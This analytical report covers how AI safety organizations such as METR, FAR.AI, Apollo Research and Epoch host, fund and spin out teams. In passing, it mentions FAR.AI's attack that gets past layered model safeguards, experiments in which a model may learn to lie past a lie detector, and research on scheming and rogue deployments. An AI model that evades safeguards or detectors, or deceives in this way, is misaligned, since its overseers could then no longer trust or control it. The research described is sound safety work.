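Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, while keeping a government advisory post for one day a week. ARC has stayed small, though in *Returning to ARC* he expected it to grow rapidly within months. He was looking for a chief of staff to take over hiring, operations and almost everything else except research direction. He thought there was a significant chance that ARC would learn within 6 to 12 months that its theory agenda would fail. A director in that position would find it hard to run an evaluator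 with more than 30 staff as well. But if the theory does fail, ARC no longer has a second agenda for its researchers to move to, though few of them would have wanted to build software tests.

### What the split may have changed

Some of METR's influence predates its independence. In September 2023, a week after announcing the spin-out, the team published its account of responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Many AI companies have since adopted such policies. The team had also tested GPT-4 before its release while it was part of ARC. Belonging to a theoretical research institute evidently did not stop companies from listening to the team or giving it access to their models.

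METR has since gained much more access. For the study of rogue deployments, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information. This is consistent with the idea that separation brings credibility, but nobody knows whether the companies would have refused ARC the same access. By 2026 the companies had more reason to want an outside assessment, and METR had three more years of work to show them.

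The clearest benefit of the split appeared in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. In his government post he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. If ARC still ran the testing team, its director would have had to step back from that team's main activity, and outsiders would have had good reason to doubt its findings about OpenAI. The conflict would have mattered later that month, when METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

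Nobody could have had this appointment in mind in 2023, but if the two teams had still been together, Christiano might have turned it down or left ARC. The separation mattered because it spared both him and METR that choice. It did not end his involvement with METR immediately. METR's *Paul Christiano* records that he served as a technical adviser and board member before ending his affiliation, so the former host's leader helped supervise METR for part of the time after the spin-out.

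This overlap also makes the effect on talent hard to judge. Christiano was the person both agendas most obviously needed, and he at first kept advising METR after the split. He was later absent from ARC because he took a government job, which he could have done without the split. METR kept most of its early team and has attracted experienced people from elsewhere in the field, including Ajeya Cotra from Open Philanthropy. There is no public evidence that any of these recruits would have refused to work for ARC. Their departures may also have hurt their former employers, a loss not included in METR's growth figures.

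No similar testing team stayed with a similar theory organization over the same years, so METR has no direct comparison. Apollo Research comes closest. It worked as an evaluator while still a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, which shows that an evaluator can function without its own legal entity. But Apollo had different founders and a host set up to sponsor other people's projects, so comparing its record with METR's cannot isolate the effect of leaving ARC.

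## FAR.AI: several agendas in one organization, and one project released

ARC separated two largely unrelated technical agendas. FAR.AI has kept its technical agendas together since 2022, and the only project it is known to have spun out, the Safe AI Forum, organizes meetings between scientists. Its history is therefore more informative about keeping agendas together than about separating them. Most of the information about that history comes from FAR.AI's own website, but grant records and tax filings can be used to check some of the financial details.

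### From lending staff to running a portfolio

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, which hired people to work on other researchers' agendas. Adam Gleave, a co-founder and now the chief executive, announced the fund in July 2022 in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)* (Gleave, 2022). It was looking for research engineers and communication specialists. *Operations Manager* (2022), a job advertisement from the same month, lists six full-time equivalents and four core partners: Gleave, Scott Emmons, Ethan Perez and Claudia Shi. The fund was also trying out collaborations with two professors' labs. It had chosen partners with different agendas and needs to test its model in a range of situations.

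At the time, the fund was itself a project sponsored by Players Philanthropy Fund. The sponsorship agreement did not let it hire employees directly, so the new operations manager would start as a contractor and might become an employee once the fund was independent. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that the sponsor granted FAR.AI $786,933 between 2022 and 2024, which may include the project's remaining balance when it left the sponsor.

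By late 2023 FAR.AI was doing most of its research in-house, in three areas. Its robustness researchers studied how AI systems fail under attack. Its value alignment researchers looked for better ways to teach a model what people want. One team developed a method for learning from written comments and used it to train a model to summarize text with only 100 samples of human feedback. The third area, model evaluation, covered tests of what models do and interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

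Only five of FAR.AI's staff were technical, fewer than two for each area, but the organization had produced 13 papers since July 2022. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) names 11 people besides Gleave who led or carried out projects, so outside collaborators or former staff must have done some of the work. In *What's New at FAR.AI*, the organization said it wished it could cultivate more agendas, but its researchers and engineers had limited time.

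FAR.AI's rule is to choose agendas that are too large for a lone academic and unattractive to companies. This rule seems to have persuaded funders. Future of Life Institute's *FAR AI, Inc* (2023) repeats it in the summary of a $1.858 million grant. But the rule only helps FAR.AI decide which agendas to start, not which of them deserve more people a year later.

### Robustness, from Go to model safeguards

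Developers train an AI model and then test it for weaknesses, because nobody can yet calculate how well it will withstand attacks the way an engineer can calculate how much load a bridge will bear. FAR.AI wanted a science of robustness that would predict how much training against attacks a model needs before it is safe enough for a given use.

The work started with the board game Go, where a team led by Tony Wang showed that KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, had serious weaknesses an opponent could exploit. This mattered for safety because it showed that a system can be superhuman in general and still fail badly against someone looking for its weak points. FAR.AI then tested whether repeated training against such attacks, or a different network design, would remove these weaknesses.

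Meanwhile, Gleave, Niki Howe and others began similar work on language models. They wanted to know whether the gap between a model's abilities and its robustness would close, stay the same or widen as models grew. To keep the experiments manageable, they trained models to classify text from simple artificial languages, with varying amounts of training against attacks. They hoped to eventually predict how much computing power an attacker would need to find an input that a model gets wrong.

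By 2025 the agenda had extended to the safeguards of the most advanced models. Developers often surround a model with several filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. FAR.AI devised an attack that gets past the filters one at a time. According to *Research*, its overview of current work, the attack succeeded in 71% of the catastrophic-risk scenarios tested, whereas conventional attacks succeeded in none. FAR.AI now tests models for several developers before and after release. It also leads a consortium building tests for the EU AI Office and collaborates with the UK AI Security Institute.

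This is the best evidence that FAR.AI's model can work. The agenda began with an experiment that had no obvious customer, and governments and companies now use its results. A separate robustness organization might have done the same, but it would have had to raise all its money based on experiments with a board game.

The agenda also drew on other research at FAR.AI. While studying how neural networks learn to plan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso began using interpretability methods to find out why the attack worked on Go programs. People who favour large organizations expect this kind of exchange between agendas. But in this case one researcher was working on two projects, which could also happen if two organizations collaborated.

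FAR.AI won its work for companies and governments while also running an office, a grant programme and a series of workshops. As with ARC Evals, the host's other activities evidently did not deter the companies. According to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, it publishes rankings of models' safety to encourage developers to invest in safety, and also advises developers and tests their models. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because FAR.AI has to rank companies publicly while keeping their cooperation. Any evaluator has this problem to some degree, but FAR.AI's other programmes give it more to lose if a developer objects to its ranking. Of all its agendas, testing has the strongest case for a separate board.

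### The agendas that lost their headings

By late 2026, FAR.AI listed two research agendas, security testing and deception. Value alignment and model evaluation were no longer listed, though FAR.AI does not seem to have announced closing either.

The work on deception probably continues parts of both. In some experiments, researchers build a detector for signs of lying in a model's internal activity, then train the model with a penalty for triggering it. The model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. FAR.AI found that honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies and the training kept the model close to its original behaviour. Such experiments need both interpretability and training from feedback, which belonged to different areas in 2023. Combining them was presumably easier under one leadership and budget than it would have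 been for two organizations.

The nearest thing to a stopped agenda is a project on inverse scaling, in which Ian McKenzie and others looked for tasks that larger models do worse than smaller ones. If there had been many, some problems would have grown worse as AI advanced, and safety researchers would have had to work on them specifically. The team found only a few, and other researchers then showed that performance on many of these recovers in still larger models. Longterm Wiki, which copies grant records, lists $50,000 for a related prize. If that was a large part of the project's cost, FAR.AI got a useful negative answer cheaply and without having to close an organization afterwards.

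FAR.AI gave no rule for stopping an agenda in either its 2023 account of the model or its current one. It said it would scale up the most promising agendas but did not explain how it would judge them, how long each would get or who would decide. This matters because being able to move people off a failing agenda is one of the main reasons to keep several in one organization. The public record does not show whether FAR.AI closed weak agendas promptly, merged them into others or let them fade. An organization can drop an internal agenda by just removing it from its website, without the notice to donors that an independent organization has to give when it shuts down.

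### What scaling up meant in people and money

The figures below come from FAR.AI and from two summaries of its tax filings, Kindora's *FAR AI INC* for 2023 and Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc* for 2024.

| Date | People | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | 6 full-time equivalents | Not published |
| 2023 | 11.5 full-time equivalents, 5 of them technical | Revenue $8.1 million, spending $2.8 million |
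| 2024 | Not published | Revenue $24.3 million, spending $8.6 million |
| January 2026 | 15 researchers | Over $30 million committed during 2025 |
| Plan for the following year | More than 30 researchers | Not published |

If "technical staff" and "researchers" mean roughly the same thing, FAR.AI's research team tripled in about two years, growing around 70% a year. That is close to the 78% annual growth Hobbhahn thought existing organizations could manage, and far below the 216% he wanted. Doubling the team in a single year would exceed 78% but still fall short of 216%.

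FAR.AI blamed a shortage of staff time for the limit on its agendas in 2023, but a lack of funding probably caused part of that shortage. It wanted to add up to five technical staff in the next 12 months, but had secured only enough funding to be comfortable adding one or two. Its revenue for the year was nearly three times its spending, which seems to contradict this. However, charities often record a grant in full when a donor promises it, even if the money must last several years or is reserved for a particular project.

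The 2024 revenue is also misleading because of a regranting fund. Open Philanthropy recommended $12 million in June 2024 for FAR.AI to give to other researchers, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. If FAR.AI recorded all of it as 2024 revenue, about half of that year's revenue was not meant for its own agendas. Spending, which tripled between 2023 and 2024, is a better guide to its size.

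*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, but one of them, Open Philanthropy, provided most of the money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a single Open Philanthropy grant of $28.675 million over three years, or about $9.6 million a year. That is only slightly more than FAR.AI spent in total in 2024, so its annual budget will probably grow less than the headline figure suggests.

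### The Safe AI Forum leaves

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) grew out of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which FAR.AI helped organize at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, which ended with a joint statement recommending technical and political measures. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had worked with FAR.AI on the meeting, then founded SAIF as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI. SAIF held two more dialogues in 2024, in Beijing in March and in Venice in September.

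FAR.AI always intended the sponsorship to be temporary, according to its announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two teams waited until SAIF had its own 501(c)(3) status before moving its activities across, and FAR.AI announced on 1 May 2025 that the move was complete. Gleave joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity to provide continuity and strategic guidance, so a leader of the former host still helps supervise it.

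FAR.AI gives different dates elsewhere. Its page about the dialogues, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the spin-out to the second half of 2024, while its profile *Conor McGurk* dates SAIF's launch as an independent non-profit to 2025. Most likely, the transfer began in late 2024 and ended in spring 2025. FAR.AI counts the Venice meeting among those SAIF held while still part of FAR.AI, so the transfer cannot have ended before September 2024. The last stage of the separation therefore probably took less than eight months, which is longer than METR's took but much shorter than that of 80,000 Hours.

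FAR.AI said that independence would let SAIF expand into new initiatives, but did not explain what the sponsorship had prevented. SAIF has widened its work beyond the dialogues. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* also lists research on AI governance, workshops and advice to other non-profits. In MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, Heide, now executive director, offers to mentor researchers on proposals for international agreements and ways to verify them. SAIF might have done all this as a sponsored project, and its founders have not publicly explained why they preferred to leave.

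The need for different operations does not explain the move well, because FAR.AI already had staff who organized events and has kept running its own workshops for researchers. Credibility is a more plausible reason, since an organization that brings Chinese and Western scientists together may want some distance from one that works closely with Western governments and AI companies. But all three dialogues took place while SAIF or its founders were working with FAR.AI, so the connection did not stop scientists from attending.

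No technical agenda appears to have left FAR.AI in the same way, and SAIF was unusually easy to release. It had its own founders from the start and needed few of FAR.AI's engineers and little of its computing cluster. A technical team would have taken people and expertise with it. In 2023, FAR.AI had five technical staff for three areas, so there was hardly a team to release. The robustness group may now be large enough, but its departure would also remove FAR.AI's main link with developers. SAIF's smooth exit is therefore weak evidence that a technical spin-out would go equally well.

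### Supporting an agenda without owning it

FAR.AI also helps agendas that belong to other people, and these arrangements divide control differently from a spin-out.

| Arrangement | Who directs the work | What FAR.AI provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team | FAR.AI | Salaries, computing, administration |
| Projects under an outside mentor | The mentor and the researchers | A home for the grant and payment of research expenses |
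| Sponsored project | The project's leaders, with FAR.AI legally responsible | Legal status, administration, advice |
| Shared office | The member organizations | Desks, meals, seminars |
| Grant to an academic | The academic | Money |

Ethan Perez's research is the clearest example of a technical agenda with an outside leader. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment (2022)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $463,693 to FAR.AI in 2022 for projects Perez led on misalignment in language models (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend). Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* lists two later grants, of $645,750 and $2.4 million, for independent researchers whom Perez would mentor. Since a revision in September 2025, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* has given a figure that corresponds to $680,000 for what seems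 to be the larger grant. The agenda gained researchers without a new board or tax application. But this kind of arrangement depends on the mentor and probably suits a series of projects better than a permanent team.

The shared office, FAR.Labs, opened in Berkeley in March 2023 and had about 40 members by the end of that year, including staff of AI Impacts and MATS. According to *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover the office's running costs. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* also lists $1.7 million in funding for FAR.Labs over three years, or about $14,000 a year for each of those 40 members. The office gives small organizations the daily contact with other researchers that supporters of large organizations value, while letting them keep their own leaders. FAR.AI has not published evidence on how often this contact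 leads to joint research.

The $12 million grant programme funds academics and independent researchers, who can use a university's payroll and computers. FAR.AI has limited capacity to assess proposals, so it considers only people nominated by established experts, though it plans to invite public applications. Cotra described the same bottleneck at Open Philanthropy, and passing the money to another organization has not removed it. Nominations also tend to favour people the experts already know.

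The four grants that FAR.AI lists are close to its own interests. One grantee is building automated attacks on language models, and another is trying to make safety training harder to undo. The other two study superhuman systems, one by explaining their decisions in games such as chess and Go, and the other by looking for ways they fail. The programme seems to add people to FAR.AI's existing agendas more than it adds new ones. That may be sensible, because FAR.AI can judge such proposals best, but it does less for the variety that the organization originally set out to support.

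### From incubator to adoption

Besides doubling its research team in 2026, FAR.AI planned to offer fellowships and internships to more than 20 people a year, hold a third annual Alignment Workshop and start a technical governance division. The division would work with governments and think tanks on ways to check developers' safety claims.

FAR.AI has carried out some of this plan. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people attended a meeting in July, in line with the promised expansion into Asia. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 people in May to discuss how outsiders can verify facts about an AI system without unrestricted access to it. Progress on the plan's research goal of three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028 will be harder to check because FAR.AI did not define a breakthrough.

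The governance division also brings FAR.AI back towards SAIF's area of work. FAR.AI announced it less than a year after SAIF became independent, so releasing the project did not make FAR.AI more specialized for long. Both organizations now have an interest in verification, SAIF through international agreements and FAR.AI through technical methods. Gleave's seat on SAIF's board may help them avoid duplicating work.

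In 2023 FAR.AI called itself an "AI safety research incubator and accelerator". By late 2026 it called itself an "AI security research and adoption non-profit", although it still listed incubation among its activities. It now describes a sequence in which its researchers develop an idea, workshops and grants draw other people into the subject, and FAR.AI turns the best results into prototypes and persuades developers and governments to use them. A successful agenda ends up in a company's safeguards or a government's tests, and the sequence doesn't include a step in which the team behind the agenda becomes a separate organization.

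## Rethink Priorities and other think tanks that hosted AI teams and released them

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that studies animal welfare, global health and AI, has hosted and released two AI teams. Epoch AI collects data on AI and forecasts its progress, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Rethink Priorities has also been preparing to release the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which does research for policymakers, mainly in Washington. A fourth team, now called Arq, came from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises European policymakers on new technology.

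| Team | Host | Origin | When it separated | Latest known form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Rethink Priorities | Outside group, sponsored from 2022 | By early 2025 | Independent 501(c)(3) |
| Apollo Research | Rethink Priorities | New organization, sponsored from 2023 | January 2026 | PBC |
| IAPS | Rethink Priorities | The host's own AI team | Not complete in May 2026 | Sponsored project |
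| Arq | Centre for Future Generations | The host's own AI programme | Date not published | Independent foundation |

### What the hosts supplied

Epoch and Apollo had their own founders and plans, and mainly needed a legal home. Epoch grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. A founding team of seven launched it as an organization the next year, with Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. Epoch also worked closely with Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team. Its first large grant, $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, came in June 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

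Marius Hobbhahn, one of the seven, left to found Apollo Research in London and chose the same sponsor. When Apollo launched in 2023, it had some starter funding and thought it could use another $4–6 million. The sponsorship let it ask American foundations for that money immediately.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Arq began inside host organizations that supplied their researchers and much of their reputation, and handled their paperwork. Rethink Priorities built up its AI Governance and Strategy team, then launched it as IAPS. According to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, the institute would do long research projects and produce quick briefings for decision-makers. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a grant of $2.9 million for salaries and other running costs.

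Max Reddel joined the Centre for Future Generations as a researcher in November 2022 and later took over its AI programme, according to the Centre's *Announcing*. The Centre's *Advanced AI* shows that the team had at least eight members at one point, including Reddel and a senior fellow. The Centre says that official EU strategies have cited its research and that it regularly briefs senior policymakers in private.

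### Why the teams left

Epoch was independent by early 2025. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an older version of its donor list, describes Epoch as an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit and includes gifts up to January 2025. Epoch does not seem to have announced when or why it left Rethink Priorities, and its published history omits the sponsorship.

Cost may have been one reason Epoch left. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million in April 2023. If Rethink Priorities charged the 6–10% that one of its staff called common, its fee on that grant was $415,000 to $690,000. Even the lower amount would have paid a senior employee for five years at the $80,000 salary Epoch advertised in 2022, and an organization of that size can afford its own administrators.

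Rethink Priorities said it spun out IAPS because both sides expected to have more impact apart. It named only one of several reasons for this, a need for different operational support. This fits the prediction that separation helps when agendas need different operations, but it is weak evidence because Rethink Priorities did not say what support IAPS needed and could not get. A policy group in Washington presumably spends more time on officials, events and lobbying rules than researchers who compare the cost-effectiveness of charities do.

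In Arq's case, the host's board made the decision. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that European institutions now treat preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) as a priority, and that a field moving so fast deserves its own institution. But a host could also respond to a subject's growing importance by giving the team more money and more of its leaders' time. To justify separation, the Centre would need a further reason, for example that a board also responsible for neurotechnology and climate interventions was too slow or knew too little about AI. The Centre did not claim this, or say whether Reddel's team had asked to leave.

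Of the four, only Apollo had to leave its host to carry out its plans, because it wanted to sell shares to investors. The other three could have continued much the same work under their hosts.

None of the teams has publicly accused its host of interfering. That may be because no host interfered, but a team that still needs its host to transfer money and contracts also has a good reason not to criticize it.

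### What the departures cost the hosts

Rethink Priorities probably lost little when Epoch and Apollo left, apart from their fees and the time spent on the transfer. A sponsor expects some projects to leave, and neither team had been doing Rethink Priorities' own research.

IAPS took more work to spin out. In late 2025 Rethink Priorities reported that the coming spin-out, together with changing US compliance rules, had put extra demands on its operations. Some of its projects ran late that year because it lacked capacity. But Rethink Priorities was also in its first full year under a single chief executive, had just made its chief operating officer permanent, and was covering for several long absences. It has not published an estimate of the hours the spin-out took.

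The separation has also been slow. IAPS still relied on Rethink Priorities' operations department in April 2026, according to IAPS's *Governance*. Its website still described it as a fiscally sponsored project beside a post from 14 May 2026, and neither organization appears to have announced since then that the separation is complete. On this evidence, IAPS was still legally part of Rethink Priorities about half a year after the host called the separation "upcoming", although people already call it a spin-out.

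Core operations accounted for about $1.9 million of the $5.75 million Rethink Priorities expected to spend in 2025. If IAPS has been helping to pay for core operations, the remaining teams will have to pay more or core operations will have to shrink. The invented example of a split left out this cost.

Rethink Priorities has started a new AI strategy team. When someone asked why it was rebuilding what it had just spun out, it answered that plenty of AI work remained outside IAPS's specialty, Washington policy research. It thought it might be especially good at incubating new groups, which it had already tried in a programme for launching projects, and at exploring new questions about the arrival of very powerful AI. It expected to spend about $25,000 on the team in 2025 and hoped to raise $525,000 by the end of 2026, less than a fifth of the Open Philanthropy grant to IAPS. Donors restrict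 most of their gifts to particular projects or causes, so Rethink Priorities cannot simply pay for a replacement team from its general funds.

The Centre for Future Generations has also kept some AI work, along with its programmes on neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. It moved its "current" AI portfolio to Arq but has not explained how the two will divide AI work between them. The Centre gave up a team that it credited with helping make it a leading voice on technology in Europe, and it may now compete with that team for donors and for policymakers' time.

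Both hosts thus kept working on AI after releasing a team, much as FAR.AI returned to governance after the Safe AI Forum left. If AI had been distracting the hosts from their other causes, they would have had good reason to drop it. The separations therefore support the argument from focus less than they seem to. They fit better with the idea that a particular team had outgrown its host or needed things the host was not set up to provide.

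### Apollo's conversion into a company

On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving Rethink Priorities to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). It had been telling foundations since 2023 that this might happen. It argued that demand for its tests and research was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also expected the safety of advanced AI to become a large market and wanted to help shape it from the start.

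The case for scale is strongest for products. A charity can grow only as fast as its donors allow, while a company that sells a useful tool can use its revenue to hire and can raise more money from investors. Apollo's first products are tools for observing and controlling AI agents that write code. Thousands of companies may want such tools, and few donors would want to pay for the sales and support staff. The case is weaker for research and testing, because METR has grown quickly as a charity.

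Apollo has therefore divided the work between a product team, which turns research into tools, and a research team, which continues to test models and study their risks. Philanthropy still pays for part of the research and for Apollo's governance work. The company raised its first round of investment from a group led by 50Y, a venture capital firm. Investors offered more than Apollo accepted, though Apollo did not publish the amount.

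The new company needed the rights to the earlier research before it could sell anything based on it. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the company bought it from the non-profit at that price. The price is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair. Safety research is also hard to value because it hardly has a market. If the products become very profitable, a price based on sales in early 2026 will look low.

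Apollo designed its board to resist pressure from investors. It set aside the third and sixth seats as "mission seats" for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders. These directors have a special mandate that allows them to put the mission before other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting.

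In January 2026 the board had three seats, so one director in three had this mandate. If Apollo adds directors one at a time, the share will fall to one in five before the sixth seat returns it to one in three. Mission directors will therefore always be in the minority. They can object, ask for evidence and, if necessary, resign in public, which could be quite effective against a company that depends on its reputation. A veto over certain decisions, such as selling the company or withholding a test result, would protect the mission better. Apollo has not announced one, although it said it was working on further safeguards.

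Apollo wants to sell its monitoring tools first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents, including some developers whose models it tests, so a harsh test result could cost it a sale. Even if nobody softens a result, managers may move the best researchers to a product that is behind schedule, or drop a study of some distant risk because no customer would pay to reduce it. The separate product team helps only if the research team has a protected budget and its own authority to publish, and even then both teams belong to one company with one board.

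On the other hand, a charity with one main donor also has to please that donor. A customer who buys a monitor finds out whether it works, while a donor may never learn whether a paper did any good. The conversion happened less than a year ago, so there has been little time for either advantage to show.

As of January 2026, Apollo had not decided what would happen to the non-profit. It said the remaining money would serve the non-profit's mission, for example by supporting the field of evaluations or research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some of that work might also benefit the company. Whoever controls the money will have to decide whether grants to Apollo's field, or perhaps to Apollo itself, are the best use of it. Their decision would be more credible if they had no stake in the company.

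### Mechanize and what a board can control

A board that can dismiss an organization's leaders still cannot stop its researchers from leaving or decide what they do next. Epoch's experience in 2025 shows that this limit matters.

That April, *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced a start-up whose goal was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. All three founders came from Epoch, where Tamay Besiroglu was a co-founder and associate director. Matthew Barnett had already left, and the other two would stay for about another month, *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported. They planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents would practise long, messy tasks and learn from a score, a method called reinforcement learning. To show the size of the market, they cited the roughly $60 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide.

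Many people in AI safety were angry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others asked whether Epoch's research had been helping developers build more powerful AI all along. One critic worried that people who had spoken freely to Epoch's forecasters, because they thought the conversations would help make AI safe, might now be more guarded. This critic wanted such organizations to hire more carefully, and perhaps to adopt professional rules on how staff use what they learn, as doctors and lawyers do.

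An Epoch employee replied that choosing staff for their opinions would create an intellectual bubble, and that the safety field should not depend on forecasts made only by its own advocates. Someone else pointed out that under the proposed rule, safety researchers who had left OpenAI over its approach to risk might also have to use their experience only in ways OpenAI liked. This is a strong objection to a general rule, but not to a narrow one that protects specific confidential information.

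Another critic blamed Epoch's choice of projects and leaders, saying it should have avoided work such as testing how well AI uses a computer and should not have given Besiroglu so much influence. But Besiroglu had been associate director since Epoch's launch in 2022, when Rethink Priorities was its sponsor and had the final say. Rethink Priorities had not prevented the appointment, so there is little reason to think the departures would have gone differently if Epoch had stayed under its sponsorship.

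Part of the quarrel was about whether Epoch had a safety mission in the first place. Jaime Sevilla, its director, said he had helped start it to gather evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), he described the mission as improving public understanding of AI. He wrote that the staff disagreed about whether faster progress would be good and that Epoch took no side. By that standard, the founders of Mechanize had not betrayed Epoch's mission.

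Donors may have understood the mission differently. One commenter asked whether an organization whose outlook changes after it has raised several years of funding should return the unspent money or pass it to someone closer to the donors' intentions. The commenter did not claim that Epoch owed anyone a refund. Any host or board could usefully ask the same question, because a legal purpose as broad as research on AI can cover work that the donors would never have supported.

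Sevilla also wrote that Epoch was "not a company incubator", and gave Apollo and Mechanize as examples of staff leaving to act on very different beliefs. Hobbhahn left for Apollo to work on preventing harm from AI, and Besiroglu left for Mechanize to speed up automation. A rule strict enough to stop Besiroglu from leaving might well have stopped Hobbhahn too.

Epoch's remedies concerned its property. If former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there, Epoch might negotiate a fair price with them. Because OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics test that no other AI company could use, Epoch also promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. These measures protect unpublished data and give Epoch some bargaining power, but they do little to stop former staff from using what they learned there, and Epoch publishes most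 of its research anyway.

Mechanize soon attracted Google's interest, although some defenders had thought the fuss excessive because start-ups with such grand aims usually fail. Early in 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. In August Google was discussing a deal worth around $1.5 billion to license its technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). By September Besiroglu and reportedly more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese news site 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider. Google wanted them to improve its models, particularly at coding. People trained partly at a non-profit with AI safety funding were therefore working on a leading developer's models about 16 months after they announced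 their company.

That does not show how much they learned at Epoch or how much they will speed up AI. Google would presumably have hired other engineers if Mechanize had never existed. But the critics were right that working at a small research group can lead people into developing more capable AI, and neither Epoch's board nor its former host had an obvious way to prevent this.

One critic had also predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money, but it raised more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch $13.2 million between 2022 and 2024, another $8.5 million in the month that Mechanize launched, and a further $26 million in 2026, most of it in a single October grant. Funding for the whole field rose over the same period, so the increase was not necessarily a reward for how Epoch handled the departures. Coefficient, its main funder, evidently still wanted the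 data and forecasts and did not hold the departures against the people who had stayed.

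## What incubation programmes and staffing surveys show

Epoch and Apollo already had founders when Rethink Priorities took them on. In 2023 the think tank also had a team try choosing promising projects first and then looking for founders. Ben Snodin, who led the team, described the results that December. His account is unusually open about costs and disappointments, although he wrote it quickly and had little confidence in many of its conclusions.

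### From 300 ideas to two projects

In the spring, Snodin (2023) had planned three experiments. The team would look for founders for projects it had already designed, look for projects to suit unusually talented founders, and employ one or two people for 3 to 12 months while they worked out what to found. The projects would aim to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. After a couple of months, the team narrowed its focus to risks from AI.

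A Rethink Priorities team started with about 300 ideas, most of them other people's. Three researchers sorted them in about 100 hours, or 20 minutes per idea. The team warned that this was shallow, and estimated a roughly 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of work. It seriously considered 19 ideas and took four to the stage of looking for founders, but ran a full search for only one, a programme to prepare university students worried about AI for careers in US policy. The programme's founders were due to start in January 2024 with about $65,000. Another idea, in AI advocacy, became a project that the team itself had been running since June.

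Between April and December 2023, incubation took about 2.5 FTE-years, mostly from the team's four members. They spent roughly another 0.4 FTE-years running the advocacy project. Snodin estimated from this that five FTE with similar skills would launch about two projects a year. The estimate scales up the one outside launch and excludes the internal project.

One launch is very little evidence. If launches happen at random at a steady rate, one launch in 2.5 FTE-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a team of five launching anything from one project every 20 years to 11 a year. The estimate also treats all launches as equally valuable. Five people could have used the same labour to work on an agenda for six months, so a launch has to achieve quite a lot to justify the effort.

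### Why the team turned to running projects itself

By the end of the year, the team no longer looked for outside founders by default and was considering running projects in-house. Snodin gave three main reasons.

The most important was money. Funders had a higher bar and took longer to decide than he expected, and they were sceptical of incubation itself. Some doubted that more projects were what the field most needed, or that founders do well with other people's ideas. They also weren't sure that a team of generalists with one to five years in the field would be good at finding founders. The team had hoped to offer people a year's salary to explore ideas, but could not do so without more funding.

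AI projects were also harder to incubate than others. Few sold a product or gave quick feedback, so experience of ordinary start-ups was less useful. Founders needed specialist knowledge, good contacts and a strong concern about the risks, because a badly run project could do harm. The team found fewer suitable founders than it expected, but it could offer them little financial security, which may have put off the most experienced.

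Running a project in-house avoids the search for a founder, but four people can run perhaps one or two projects before they have no time to start another.

Snodin also noticed that many of the ideas didn't need a new organization. A new research agenda, for example, often needed only an existing team willing to take it up. He thought this was typical of AI safety. One commenter similarly argued that a large think tank can start a project more easily because it already has the staff, money and reputation that a new group would have to build up. The list of ideas that Rethink Priorities published in 2023 fits this view, since several research organizations were already working on standards for AI companies to adopt, and FAR.AI was already giving alignment researchers technical support.

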